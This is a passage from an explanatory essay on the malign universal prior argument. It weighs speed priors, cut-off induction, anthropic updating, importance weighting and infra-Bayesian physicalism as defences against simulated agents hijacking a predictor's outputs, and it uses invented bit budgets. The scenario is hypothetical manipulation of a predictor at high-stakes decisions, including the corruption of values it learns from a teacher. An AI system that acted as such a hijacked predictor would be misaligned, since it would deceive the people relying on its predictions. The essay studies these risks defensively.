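| Intended, simulating the whole universe | 240 | 10<sup>120</sup> | 399 | 639 |
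| Simulators | 180 | 10<sup>140</sup> | 465 | 645 |
| Camera's surroundings only | 600 | 10<sup>9</sup> | 30 | 630 |

The simulators led the intended hypothesis by 60 bits under the universal prior, but under this speed prior they trail it by six, because their program takes 10<sup>20</sup> times as long. The local model beats both. With Schmidhuber's version, which counts length twice, the simulators would come first, about 54 bits ahead of the intended hypothesis. So whether a speed prior stops them can depend on which speed prior we choose.

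The penalty is also milder than it looks. Even 10<sup>140</sup> steps add only 465 bits, and a realistic model of a room with a person in it could easily take millions of bits to write down. If the local model in the table needed 700 bits instead of 600, both programs that simulate a universe would beat it. Filan and colleagues proved that slow programs lose their influence as the data grow, but only if their running time grows faster than that of some rival. A program that is always 10<sup>100</sup> times slower than its rival has an extra penalty of about 332 bits, however long the record becomes.

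A speed prior still predicts well when the data come from a fast source. If a program of 100 bits prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps, the formula gives those bits a probability of at least 2<sup>−100</sup>/n². The predictor's total loss is then at most 100 + 2 log<sub>2</sub> n bits, or about 140 bits after a million places, compared with a limit of about 100 for the universal prior. More generally, Filan and colleagues proved that on any sequence a program can print in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n), the number of errors either speed prior makes grows at most logarithmically with n. For sources that involve chance, they proved a bound only for their own variant. They suspect no such bound holds for Schmidhuber's but left the question open.

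Both speed priors are computable, unlike the universal prior, but neither is practical. Filan and colleagues' method for calculating their variant takes doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2<sup>n</sup> and reaches about 10<sup>308</sup> for ten bits. Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time. Neither can be computed in polynomial time, because Putnam's construction would then produce a polynomial-time computable sequence that defeats the predictor at every step, contradicting the error bounds. Each speed prior therefore takes longer to compute than the sources it is guaranteed to learn, just as the universal prior is harder to compute than any source it is guaranteed to learn.

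### Programs too slow to matter

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist also based an objection on running time, and presented it as a dilemma. The simulators live inside a program, so they can calculate only computable things. Their program has a lot of weight in the universal prior, but they can't compute that prior, so they can't work out what its users will predict or do. In any universe that the simulators can compute, people must be using a computable method instead. Those people want answers in a reasonable time, so their method probably favours fast programs and gives very little weight to a slow program that simulates a whole universe. The simulators could study that method, but their program would have too little weight to influence its predictions.

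The simulators provably can't compute the universal prior, but it is a conjecture that this prevents them from understanding it well enough to exploit it. The other half of the dilemma assumes that practical methods penalise slow programs heavily, and the table shows that even an explicit speed prior may not penalise them enough. One reader also doubted that all good inductive methods favour fast calculation, since physicists accept theories whose consequences take extremely long to compute.

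Even with a computable prior, the simulators run into a regress if they study it by simulation. Their program would contain a second universe, in which a predictor runs many programs, including the simulators' own. That copy of their program would contain the second universe again, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, because most of the computing time goes to irrelevant galaxies and other programs.

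Suppose the simulators start this project at step 10<sup>20</sup> of their own program, and each step of the inner copy takes them a million steps. When their program reaches step 10<sup>27</sup>, the copy has only reached about step 10<sup>21</sup>. If the predictor reads their message at step 10<sup>25</sup>, they will see this happen in the simulation only long after they had to write the message, so they can't use the simulation to decide what to write.

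A reader named no flaw in this calculation but replied that people often influence a process without reproducing it. Suppose a government recruits ten experts to advise it. One of them can guess which signs of competence the officials will look for, and where the other nine are weak, without building copies of the government and the other experts. Chess programs do something similar when they evaluate a position by assuming that both players will eventually move at random. This is a poor model of an opponent, but it can be good enough to find strong moves.

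The simulators could likewise guess that the predictor will go on reading the same place. nostalgebraist accepted that such shortcuts might work for finding the place, but thought deciding what to write there would be much harder, because the simulators would have to forecast the distant future of another world. Someone else pointed out that the other nine experts can use the same tricks, so an expert who wants to control the decision must be much better at using them.

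nostalgebraist also questioned whether rough models are safe in this case. In some problems, a small simplification changes the answer only slightly. In others, it removes the thing that matters most. Air has very little friction, but a theory that ignores it leaves out the thin layer of slow air next to an aeroplane's wing, and so gets the forces on the wing wrong. The simulators would be using an approximation of a prior, containing programs whose inhabitants use a rougher approximation, and so on. nostalgebraist didn't know whether the predictions would settle down as the levels continued, and none of the replies proved that they would.

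The objection is weaker against Matolcsi's version. His simulators run many copies of a situation like ours and don't need to know how much weight their own universe has in anyone's prior. They still need to know well enough what the predictor would conclude, but they can learn this by studying ordinary reasoners in universes like their own.

### Induction with a cut-off

A stricter way to exclude slow programs is to set a time limit. Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) defines a version of induction that uses only programs of exactly N bits, run on a machine that has a fixed amount of memory and stops each program after T steps. All the programs start with equal weight, and Bayes' rule then updates the weights.

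Simple programs still have an advantage. Suppose N is 1,000, and a predictor can be written in 100 bits. The remaining 900 bits can be anything, so 2<sup>900</sup> of the 2<sup>1000</sup> programs make the same predictions. Together they have 2<sup>−100</sup> of the weight, the same as a 100-bit program has in the universal prior.

The earlier proof of the regret bound therefore still works. For every program p that fits within the limits,

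expected total loss of the mixture ≤ expected total loss of p + K(p),

where K(p) is the length of the shortest version of p that fits. The true source doesn't have to fit within the limits, as long as some program that does fit predicts it well. The bound also doesn't require later data to resemble earlier data. For example, it covers a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then has to classify animals indoors, provided that some short, fast program can do both. Bushnaq proves a version of the invariance theorem too, in which switching to another machine may require more time and memory.

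The theorem doesn't show that a good, fast predictor exists. Bushnaq observes that people predict many things well with the computing power they have, but he doesn't know why this is possible. Putnam's argument still applies because the mixture is computable. To generate the sequence that defeats the mixture, a program would have to run the whole mixture, which would normally take far more than T steps.

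With a realistic time limit, none of the programs can simulate a universe from its beginning. This excludes Christiano's simulators in their original form, but it also excludes the intended hypothesis. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a supporter of cut-off induction welcomed this, because scientists mostly work with fast approximations. An opponent replied that scientists judge a theory by its own simplicity, and don't add the length of every approximation they use to get results from it. The opponent also asked how we know that the surviving programs will generalise well and have no goals if they aren't meant to describe reality.

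*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that a speed prior probably won't help, because a program that reasons about simulators without simulating them might survive it. Suppose aliens have built many physical copies of Earth and plan to interfere with them. A hypothesis can contain a short, efficient reasoning algorithm that is given the laws of physics and estimates the probability that this Earth is one of the copies, so it doesn't need to represent the aliens' whole universe. The post suggests something like a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

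A commenter objected that the algorithm would still have to simulate the aliens to find out what message they wanted to send, and asked why an Earth with interference should get more weight than one without. The counting arguments by Dai and Matolcsi offer an answer to the second question, if we accept their assumptions. The first objection is harder to answer. If a reasoner concluded that someone would probably interfere but didn't know how, its predictions would become vaguer without favouring anyone. To be manipulated, it would also have to guess what the simulators want, and nobody has shown that a short program can do this within a realistic time limit.

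Such a program would also have to compete with direct descriptions of the data. The supporter of cut-off induction argued that the shortest way to write a predictor would almost never be a general learning program that runs another predictor. The opponent answered that even a moderately complex world could take more bits to describe than many learning programs do.

Both points can be right, because a learning program doesn't need to contain a description of the world, but it loses bits while it learns. Suppose the world takes 10,000 bits to describe and the learning program takes 1,000. If the program starts from the same prior as the mixture that contains it, it may lose another 10,000 bits, for a total of 11,000, which is 1,000 more than the direct description. If it starts from a better prior and loses only 6,000, its total is 7,000, which is 3,000 fewer than the direct description. An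 anthropic update is one way to improve its prior, so an observer-centred mixture could favour a reasoner that makes the update for itself. That reasoner might have no aims, but the error bound doesn't guarantee this.

The two commenters did not agree on what the bound guarantees. As with the universal prior, the bound allows one damaging lie at an important decision if the program with aims is much shorter than the honest one. But if the honest program takes 300 bits and the program with aims takes 310, the program with aims has only about a thousandth of the honest program's weight and can hardly affect the prediction.

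The bound therefore rules out serious manipulation if the honest program is sufficiently shorter than all the programs with aims combined, but it doesn't show that the honest program is that short. It also assumes that the programs can only output predictions. The supporter acknowledged that on a real computer, a program might try to interfere with the hardware running it.

### Neural networks

A neural network calculates its output from its input using many adjustable values, called parameters. According to *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a sufficiently large convolutional network would also fail to make the anthropic update. These networks apply the same small set of parameters at every position on a grid, so they could simulate the Game of Life by storing its rule once. The post doesn't prove that training would produce a network with simulators in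 it.

Christiano thinks that networks that never reuse parameters are probably safe. If it took 20 bits to set the parameters for one cell at one step, simulating a million steps on a grid of a million cells would take 20 trillion bits. A simulated universe would then lose all the advantage of having simple laws. Forbidding reuse works like a penalty on computation far more severe than one bit for each doubling of the running time.

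Christiano asked a related question in *Open question* (2018): could the smallest circuit that makes good predictions contain an agent that predicts well only because it wants to survive? Every operation adds to a circuit's size, so the smallest one might have no room for such an agent. But it might still contain a learning process, if learning the answers takes fewer operations than storing them, and that process could produce an agent. Christiano didn't know whether the danger was real, but he wanted a strong argument that it wasn't.

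Bushnaq proved an error bound for neural networks that closely resembles the one for cut-off induction. The learner starts with equal weight on all parameter settings in some region and updates by Bayes' rule. If settings that make nearly the same predictions as a good network occupy 1/2<sup>300</sup> of the region's volume, the learner's expected total loss exceeds that network's by at most 300 bits, plus a small tolerance for each prediction. The volume of settings plays the role that program length plays in the universal prior. But engineers don't normally train networks by exact Bayesian updating, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the networks they use.

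It also doesn't show that a network's prior favours the same hypotheses as a prior over programs, even though some experiments suggest that networks favour simple functions. Bushnaq offers two conjectures about this. The first is that cut-off induction with enough time and memory predicts about as well as any neural network, apart from the bits needed to describe the network's design. He thinks something like this is true, because a program can simulate a network. The second is that a neural network predicts about as well as any program within the limits, apart from a fixed number of bits. He thinks this is false in general, because his definition of a network includes families of polynomials, which probably don't behave much like programs. It might hold for networks that can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory. Transformers, the networks used in language models, can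 do this if they write out intermediate steps, but Bushnaq found the conjecture harder to prove for them than he had expected.

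## Anthropic updating as a replacement for the plain universal prior

Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the simulators' initial advantage. They consider only the data streams that people use for important decisions, while the universal prior needs bits to exclude every other source of data. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* raises a more direct remedy, a "naturalized" prior that includes the anthropic update. The reasoner would then know from the start what the simulators know about its situation.

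### Conditioning on how people use the data

Let D be the set of hypotheses in which somebody feeds the data stream to a reasoner of this kind for an important decision. We can condition on D as we would on any other fact. We delete every hypothesis outside D and divide the remaining weights by their total, w(D):

M<sub>D</sub>(x) = (the sum of w<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i</sub>(x) over all hypotheses in D) / w(D)

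The saving is −log<sub>2</sub> w(D) bits for every hypothesis that remains. In the invented budget for one camera, aiming at important decisions saved the simulators 90 bits, so w(D) is 2<sup>−90</sup>. The total might be made up as follows:

| What the reasoner knows from the start | Bits saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The data come from a sensor that feeds a reasoner | 55 | Invented |
| The decision is important | 10 | Xu's guess of one decision in a thousand |
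| The reasoner uses a particular universal machine | 25 | The middle of Xu's range |

The intended hypothesis belongs to D, so its weight rises from 2<sup>−240</sup> to 2<sup>−150</sup>. The simulators in that budget write their message into a single cell of their own universe, where nobody bases a decision on it, so their program is outside D and strict conditioning removes it. A cautious designer might not trust the definition of D that far, and could give half the weight to M<sub>D</sub> and half to the plain universal prior. Apart from the one bit this adds to every hypothesis, the intended hypothesis then takes 150 bits and the simulators still take 180. The intended hypothesis now leads by the 30 bits that the simulators need in order to exist and try, which is a ratio of about a billion to one.

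The combined prior also keeps the universal prior's guarantee, with a limit on regret that is at most one bit higher for any hypothesis. For the intended hypothesis, the limit falls from 240 bits to 151.

D needs careful wording, however. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* stresses that nobody inside a program can compute the universal prior, so no hypothesis would qualify if D required someone to use the prior exactly. D therefore has to include people who use an approximation or only reason about the prior, and the designer has to decide how rough an approximation counts.

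### Whether a short program could do it without agents

Michael Cohen, who doubted that simulators could aim at the output, thought the universal prior might already contain this repair. He argued that a fairly short program could carry out the anthropic update, since Christiano had described it in a few sentences. The program would run through all other programs with their usual weights, keep those whose worlds contain somebody using data for an important decision, and print what such people observe. It would predict as well as the simulators do until the decision, and it would keep predicting accurately afterward because no agent controls its output.

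The direct program and the simulators both need 150 bits to pick out this camera's data from all the important streams, so only their other bits matter to the comparison. Cohen estimated these at 30 bits for the direct program, with a range of 18 to 100, and 96 bits for the simulators, which he later revised to about 81. On his estimates, the direct program is shorter by at least 51 bits and the prior is safe. But if the simulators need only 30 bits, as in the invented budget, the two are level and each controls half of the prediction.

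Christiano disagreed about the direct program. It has to describe the universal prior in the prior's own language, so it must include an interpreter for that language. He argued that even a simple interpreter is much longer than the simplest universes one can write in that language.

Cohen replied that this overhead affects the simulators just as much, because an advanced civilisation can exist only in a universe that supports general computation. He thought that universes which organise themselves into simple computations should be at least as common as those which organise themselves into simple life, and he counted the updated prior as a simple computation. He accepted that others could reasonably have different intuitions. Christiano's position seems stronger, because natural selection gives us some reason to expect agents with goals in many universes, and we know of no comparable process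 that would lead a universe to perform this particular calculation.

Christiano also expected a search for important decisions to take more bits to describe than a search for deliberate signs, the idea that had led Cohen to lower his estimate. Simulators can produce whichever sign is easiest to describe, but the direct program has to use the concept of an important decision. Cohen guessed that the two descriptions differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits. A program that looks for signs must also specify which of several signs to follow and how to turn it into bits. Neither wrote out such a program, and a difference of 15 bits would give one side more than 99.99 per cent of the weight.

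### A designer who changes the prior

All these figures are lengths of programs in the universal prior. A designer who replaces that prior with M<sub>D</sub> changes the weights of all the existing programs without adding a new one, and no hypothesis has to include a description of the update. Christiano drew the same distinction when he told Cohen that his claim was about the universal prior, not a version modified to make the update.

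Building the update in from outside avoids the extra bits, but someone has to define "reasoner", "decision" and "importance" precisely enough for a formula to sort hypotheses by them. A listener can use common sense to fill the gaps in a vague definition, but a formula can't, and simulators would look for those gaps.

One reader of *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* proposed an indirect method that avoids defining importance by letting hypotheses quote the agent's source code using very few bits. Suppose the code is 10,000 bits long. Under the plain prior, a hypothesis that locates the camera by searching for a computer running this code has to include all 10,000 bits, which makes it far too long to compete. If quoting the code takes very few bits, the hypothesis otherwise needs only the laws of physics, the starting conditions and an instruction to read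 the input of a computer running the code. The reader expected this to bring the correct hypothesis into the same range as the simulators, but thought the remaining uncertainty would need a separate method.

### Which machine the reasoner uses

The saving from the choice of universal machine, in the last row of the table, is called the lexical update. Simulators whose own physics has a very short description on machine V can infer that the people worth targeting probably use V or a similar machine.

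An update that covered only importance would leave this out. In the invented budget, it would save 65 bits instead of 90, leaving the intended hypothesis at 175 bits. Its lead over the simulators would shrink from 30 bits to five, or odds of 32 to 1.

One sceptic thought the simulators' gain would cancel out. Suppose that we use V, but that our universe is simplest on another machine, U. Simulators with a short description on V would mostly want to influence universes that are simple on V, so they would have less interest in ours. Christiano answered that the intended hypothesis has the same difficulty, since it too has to specify our universe on V. The sceptic then worked through the comparison with a program that makes only the importance update, and withdrew the objection:

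| | Bits needed on V |
|---|---|
| Direct program | K<sub>V</sub>(U) + K<sub>V</sub>(V) + bits to pick us out |
| Simulators | K<sub>V</sub>(U) + bits to pick us out |

Here K<sub>V</sub>(U) is the length of the shortest description of U on V. Both the direct program and the simulators have to identify U as the machine on which the universes worth influencing are simple. The direct program also has to specify V to determine whose decisions to look for, while the simulators learn V from their own physics. The simulators' advantage is therefore K<sub>V</sub>(V), the number of bits in the shortest description of V on V itself.

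A designer can remove this advantage more easily than they can define importance, because they chose the machine and know which one it is. However, the people described by D would now be using the updated prior instead of the plain one, so the definition of D refers to the prior that D helps to define. A program can refer to its own text without contradiction, but the designer would still have to check that exactly one prior satisfies the definition.

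### Self-indication and self-sampling

Philosophers also use the word "anthropic" for rules about how the number of observers in a world should affect its probability. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* summarises the two main rules. Suppose one person wakes up in a white room if a fair coin lands heads, ten people wake up in identical white rooms if it lands tails, and nobody else exists. Under the self-indication assumption, you weight each world by the number of its observers who have your evidence, so on waking in a white room you give tails a probability of 10/11. Under the self-sampling assumption, you weight each world by the share of its observers who have your evidence. Everyone in either world sees a white room, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2.

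If you then learn that you are in room 1, both answers change. Self-indication now gives tails a probability of 1/2, because one person in each world has this evidence. Self-sampling gives tails a probability of 1/11, because that person is everyone in the heads world but only a tenth of the people in the tails world.

Conditioning on D requires neither self-sampling nor self-indication. D concerns what people do with the data, and conditioning on it would help even a reasoner in a world with a single observer. But D may include many places with the same data. M<sub>D</sub> then divides the probability among them using the universal prior's weights, which depend on how many bits it takes to locate each place, as in UDASSA. If a program has to pick out one of the ten rooms by number, the extra bits cancel the effect of the extra people, and the result is like self-sampling. Dai's physical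 copies of a planet keep their extra weight, so the result there is closer to self-indication.

### Simulated decisions also look important

Conditioning can't change the odds between two hypotheses that both satisfy the condition. Simulators who only write in a cell are outside D, but they could build a reasoner of the right kind, feed it the same data and let it make what appears to be the same decision. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* calls this simulation warfare. In this scenario, alien civilisations guess what data people will collect before asking their question, then build many updated reasoners and give each one those data, followed by a manipulative message. If the aliens guess well, most of the reasoners that ever receive the data belong to them. A predictor that knows it is one of the reasoners receiving the data should then expect the message.

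Suppose simulators of this kind also need 180 bits under the plain prior. They and the intended hypothesis both belong to D, so the update divides both weights by the same total and leaves the simulators' 60-bit lead unchanged.

Requiring the reasoner's surroundings to be physically real might exclude simulations from D, but the aliens could instead use physical copies of a planet, as in Dai's version of the argument. The post calls these copies zoos. The people in them are as real as we are, and their decision matters to them. It differs from ours mainly in how much of the universe depends on it.

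### Weighting by what is at stake

Matolcsi's remedy of weighting each situation by its importance relies on that difference. In his story about the territorial dispute, large parts of the universe depend on the decision if the people making it are in the real world. If they are in a simulation that uses few resources, they control only the small region the simulators allotted to them. If simulated decisions outnumber real ones by a thousand to one but each controls a billionth as much, the real ones still count for a million times as much in total.

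In bits, stakes that are 2<sup>−80</sup> as large count against the simulators exactly as 80 extra bits of description would:

| | Intended hypothesis | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Description, without the update | 240 | 180 |
| Smaller stakes | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 240 | 260 |

The intended hypothesis leads by 20 bits, or about a million to one, without any anthropic update. If the stakes are proportional to the amount of matter that a decision controls, a decision about only a fifth of the Earth's mass has about 2<sup>80</sup> times the stakes of a simulation on one kilogram of hardware.

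The stakes depend partly on what each decision controls and partly on what the decision-maker values. Matolcsi assumes a decision-maker who cares about all consequences in proportion to their size. A person who cared only about their own next hour would have as much at stake in a good simulation as in the real world, so the weighting would not help them. Matolcsi admits he has no good answer for people who want to be selfish.

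Some simulations might also be very large, or their owners might reward simulated people with resources in the outer universe. Matolcsi replies that deciding well in the outer universe would then be even more important, so real decisions still matter more in total. This reply works if people in the outer universe face a similar decision, with data the reasoner can't distinguish from its own. If nobody there does, the relevant comparison is between our universe and a large simulation, and the 80 bits could shrink considerably.

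Anthropic updating is difficult in practice because the reasoner needs to know the stakes before it has learned anything about the world. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of a universe where only some regions are habitable. Decisions made near those regions should count for more, but the reasoner can't apply this rule without knowing where they are. If it uses a mistaken measure of importance, aliens can give their zoos control of a worthless region that scores highly on that measure. With the numbers in the table above, inflating the apparent stakes by a factor of a million would be enough to bring the simulators level. The post expresses pessimism about getting the measure right in advance, and reports that Christiano was pessimistic too.

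The reader who suggested quoting the source code thought that nobody needs to write a measure of importance by hand, because an agent that cares about consequences and has the right values will automatically pay most attention to the situations where its choices matter most. But somebody still has to give the agent those values. If it learns them by watching a human teacher, simulators can target its predictions of what the teacher will do, and so corrupt the values that were supposed to protect it.

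### Beliefs and bets

Importance weighting doesn't change the probability of being in a simulation. The size of the stakes doesn't make the observed data any more or less likely, so by Bayes' rule the odds remain about 10<sup>18</sup> to 1 in the simulators' favour. The weighting matters when we choose an action, because an action's expected value weights each possible gain or loss by its probability.

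Matolcsi applies this to himself. He thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a short simulation, which might end with a message in the sky thanking him for his work. He would still refuse to bet a friend $100 that the message will appear, because his winnings would be worthless if the simulation were about to end, and he would lose real money if it were not.

Asking a predictor for plain probabilities is therefore dangerous even if it answers correctly. In the sealed room case, it would still report the simulators' false conclusion as the most probable one. People would have to ask for predictions weighted by stakes, which are more like betting odds than beliefs. A predictor using the figures above would give the simulators' version odds of one in a million. If it really were in a simulation, it would lose 20 bits when the false conclusion arrived, but that mistake would have almost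 no consequences.

Copies are easy to count twice, once in the probabilities and again in the stakes. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses a problem in which this double counting loses a person money. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet on a fair coin that wins $15.02 on heads and loses $14.99 on tails. She then sleeps, and wakes once if the coin landed heads or twice if it landed tails, with no memory of the first waking at the second. At each waking she can take another bet, which loses $19.99 on heads and wins $5.01 on tails.

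The Sunday bet is slightly favourable, so she accepts it. On waking, self-indication gives tails a probability of 2/3, because tails means twice as many wakings. Suppose she also follows evidential decision theory, which counts everything her choice is evidence for. If she accepts now, she will accept at the other waking too, so tails would bring her $10.02 in total. The expected gain is 2/3 × $10.02 − 1/3 × $19.99, or about two cents. So she accepts every bet, and she loses $4.97 whichever way the coin landed.

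The post still defends her beliefs. She would commit on Sunday to taking only the first bet if she could, but if she can't, the later bet is still reasonable given what she believes when she wakes. The post argues that it would be strange to adjust our beliefs about a coin to fit our theory of decision or how much we care about other people. Matolcsi takes nearly the opposite view, that probabilities in such cases are useful only for calculating expected values. On either view, the double counting can lead to the wrong result. If the simulators' 180 bits already reflect a trillion copies, multiplying the stakes by a trillion because all the copies choose alike would reduce the simulators' total from 260 bits to 220 and put them 20 bits ahead.

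Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disputed whether changing how the reasoner makes decisions could be enough. One proposed that an agent should refuse to do what simulators want. They would then gain nothing by simulating it, so the hypothesis that they do would lose its weight. Another answered that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any policy, and that nothing marks a malign hypothesis as malign. The agent may know only that its model predicts disaster for most of the available actions.

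Importance weighting faces the same objection. To apply the weights, the reasoner has to examine its hypotheses separately, recognise which ones describe a simulation, and estimate how much its decision controls in each. A predictor that reports only the probability of the next bit has added its hypotheses together, and nobody can recover the stakes under each one from that number.

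## Other proposed repairs and what each gives up

Importance weighting leaves the simulators in the prior and relies on the reasoner to discount them when it acts. Other proposals try to remove their advantage before that point. The most mathematical one, infra-Bayesian physicalism, changes what a hypothesis describes, so that the intended hypothesis no longer has to specify where the sensor is.

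### Which programs the world is running

An observer-centred hypothesis needs a rule for turning the state of the world into one camera's signal. Simulators save bits by working out the camera's location themselves. According to *Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* (2021), they may not need to choose their target in advance if the target is an agent. AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as input, so simulators could watch a simple place where those actions might appear and work out which world they were dealing with before replying.

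*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) removes the rule. A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of many programs. Logic determines those outputs, but nobody knows all of them, so the agent considers many possible tables of programs and their outputs. A calculation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the world is running.

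Roughly, a program counts as running if the world would look different had its output been different. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of 7 × 9. If somebody types this into a working calculator, the display shows 63, and that history is compatible only with tables in which the answer is 63. If nobody ever multiplies the two numbers or lays out seven rows of nine objects, the history is equally compatible with a table in which the answer is 42, so the computation isn't running.

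The dependence can also be partial. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0. Whichever the output, the lamp is on with probability at least 0.3 and off with probability at least 0.1. Kosoy and Appel proved that the probability that the program isn't running is at most the sum of these minimums, which is 0.4.

The agent locates itself in the world by working out which inputs its source code is running on. It knows from the start that it is a running program, so it doesn't need data to rule out being a cloud of dust. This also helps it avoid some strange beliefs. Under an observer-centred prior, the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black is only slightly longer than the ordinary one, because an all-black picture has a short description. An agent with that prior might therefore worry that throwing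 a towel over its camera would change the laws of physics. If the laws are written in terms of atoms, an exception for a camera would be very long, because a camera is a very complicated arrangement of atoms.

Ordinary probabilities don't work for this purpose because, as Kosoy has explained, if the agent had a single probability distribution over the tables, the bridge transform would imply that more or less every program is always running. The theory therefore relies on infra-Bayesianism, which she told AXRP that she and her colleagues developed for cases where we can't assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian belief is a set of probability distributions, none of which counts as more likely than another. The agent chooses the action whose worst expected result over the set is best. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, of which at least 40 are white, at least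 30 are black, and the other 30 could be either color. The agent would value a ticket at $4 if it pays $10 when a white ball is drawn, and at $3 if it pays $10 when a black ball is drawn.

### What Kosoy and Appel proved and what they expect

Kosoy and Appel proved that the bridge transform always exists, that applying it twice gives the same answer as applying it once, and that a more detailed description of the physical world never makes the agent less certain about which programs are running. They also showed that a selfish agent evaluates each policy as it does in the usual theory if it is separate from its environment and nobody simulates it in situations that don't occur. All these proofs assume finitely many programs and a fixed time limit.

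They expect physicalist agents to learn faster, but they have no theorem about learning. Such a theorem would matter even without simulators, because extra bits can hurt an agent more than a predictor. An eight-digit password takes only 27 bits to describe, but an agent guessing it may need 100 million attempts. They also haven't defined a physicalist counterpart of the universal prior. Kosoy suspects that two physicalist agents in the same world would come to agree, so a machine wouldn't believe in simulators if its users had no reason to, but she said she had neither a proof nor an exact statement of this result.

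They expect the simulators to lose their overwhelming lead, not to disappear. We can see why by reworking the invented budget for one camera. The intended hypothesis no longer needs 180 bits for the camera's location, so it takes 60 bits, all for the laws of physics. The simulators still need 30 bits to exist and try. If they chose which universe to imitate according to the same prior, choosing ours would take another 60 bits, for a total of 90, which is 30 more than the intended hypothesis needs.

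But simulators still prefer universes where people make important decisions and use a particular universal machine. If these preferences save 10 and 25 bits, as we assumed earlier, simulators need only 25 bits to choose our universe. That brings their total to 55, and they lead by five bits. This assumes that they run the agent on its data for every important decision in the universes they choose. Picking only some of those decisions would take more bits.

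This is close to what Christiano and Kosoy disagreed about in the discussion of Wentworth's review. Christiano accepted that removing the location cost takes away one of the simulators' advantages, but argued that they keep another, which is aiming at influential decisions. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could then explain about the laws of physics that the true one couldn't. In the reworked budget, her question is about the 35 bits that the simulators save through their preferences.

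The size of the lead matters because Kosoy and Appel's defence has the agent keep every hypothesis above some threshold weight and act only when all of them agree. If the threshold is one in a thousand, at most 1,000 hypotheses can qualify. If each makes definite predictions and the data settle every disagreement, each disagreement eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the agent has to hold back at most 999 times. If the simulators are five bits ahead, the intended hypothesis has about 3 per cent of the weight, well above the threshold. If they are 60 bits ahead, the threshold would have to be below one in 10<sup>18</sup> to include it, and the agent might hold back almost forever. Christiano put the practical limit at a lead of about 30 bits.

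### Agents that can't object to suffering

The 2021 theory's bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world could always reveal the program. The theory's agents judge every action by its worst case, so an agent that wants to prevent some computation, such as a simulation of a person in pain, has to assume that the computation is running whatever the agent does. Its wish to prevent the computation therefore can't affect its choices.

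Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It implies that a selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and can never object to more copies of itself being created. An agent that cares about other people could never prefer an empty world to one full of misery. Humans do have preferences that the principle rules out, and the explanation Kosoy and Appel favour is that humans aren't perfect physicalists. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) argues that infra-Bayesianism itself implies the principle, given some reasonable extra assumptions, and calls this a significant flaw.

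*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents Kosoy's new bridge transform, which lets an agent conclude that a program isn't running. It starts from the possibilities in which as few programs as possible are running. This removes the monotonicity principle, but it also loses a property proved in 2021: an agent that narrows its beliefs can now sometimes have to consider new possibilities about what is running, which never happened under the old transform. An agent that knows nothing about how computation and physics are connected can even end up certain that there is no connection. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. The 2025 post describes the lack of a theory of learning as the biggest remaining gap, so nobody yet knows how serious the loss is.

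### A sequence of smaller fixes

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* tries a series of smaller changes, most of which came up in earlier sections. Each blocks some simulators but not others.

| Problem | Proposed fix | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The prior ignores the fact that the data feed a reasoner | Build in the anthropic update | Aliens can simulate reasoners of the same kind |
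| Simulated reasoners outnumber real ones | Exclude simulations as unreal | Aliens can build physical copies of Earth |
| Physical copies outnumber the original | Weight each by its influence | Someone must define influence before the reasoner has learned anything |
| Hypotheses include aliens that nobody needs to predict a person | Penalise computation | A short program can reason about aliens without simulating them |
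| Short programs can still reason about aliens | Use neural networks that never reuse parameters | Useful networks do reuse them |

The last fix gives up a great deal, because a network that can't reuse parameters has to learn to recognise a cat separately in each corner of a picture. The post suggests studying why such networks seem safe, in the hope that some of the argument also applies to networks that do reuse them.

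The reader who suggested letting hypotheses quote the agent's source code also proposed splitting the problem in two. The first task is to bring the true hypothesis's weight into the same range as the simulators'. Besides the source code, the designer could let hypotheses specify ready-made models of physics, or even the rule for reading the agent's sensor, in very few bits. Like physicalism, this aims to reduce the bits needed to locate the agent, but it doesn't require a new theory of what a hypothesis is.

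The second task is to act sensibly while both kinds of hypothesis still have substantial weight. Suppose the agent is learning what to do by watching a human teacher. The true hypothesis and the simulators' predict most of the same behavior from the teacher and differ only at some later times. The reader proposed that the agent should identify the times when its hypotheses' predictions differ and give those times very little weight when it infers the teacher's goals.

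An agent trained like this might learn that its teacher wants to earn money and stay healthy this year, but not what the teacher wants the money for in ten years. It would learn only instrumental goals, things people want because they help with something else. The post describes this as a decent approach for anyone content with such goals, who could then use the limited agent to help build a better one. The approach still depends on the first task. If the true hypothesis has too little weight to be noticed, the agent will see no disagreement and will trust the simulators' account of the teacher.

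### Letting people supply the prior

In 2020 Christiano blamed the problem on a bad choice of prior. The universal prior doesn't include the anthropic update, but the inhabitants of some of its short programs can make that update, so they have a better prior than the predictor that contains them and take over its predictions. He concluded that the predictor should start with a prior that none of its hypotheses could improve on, and that human judgement might supply one.

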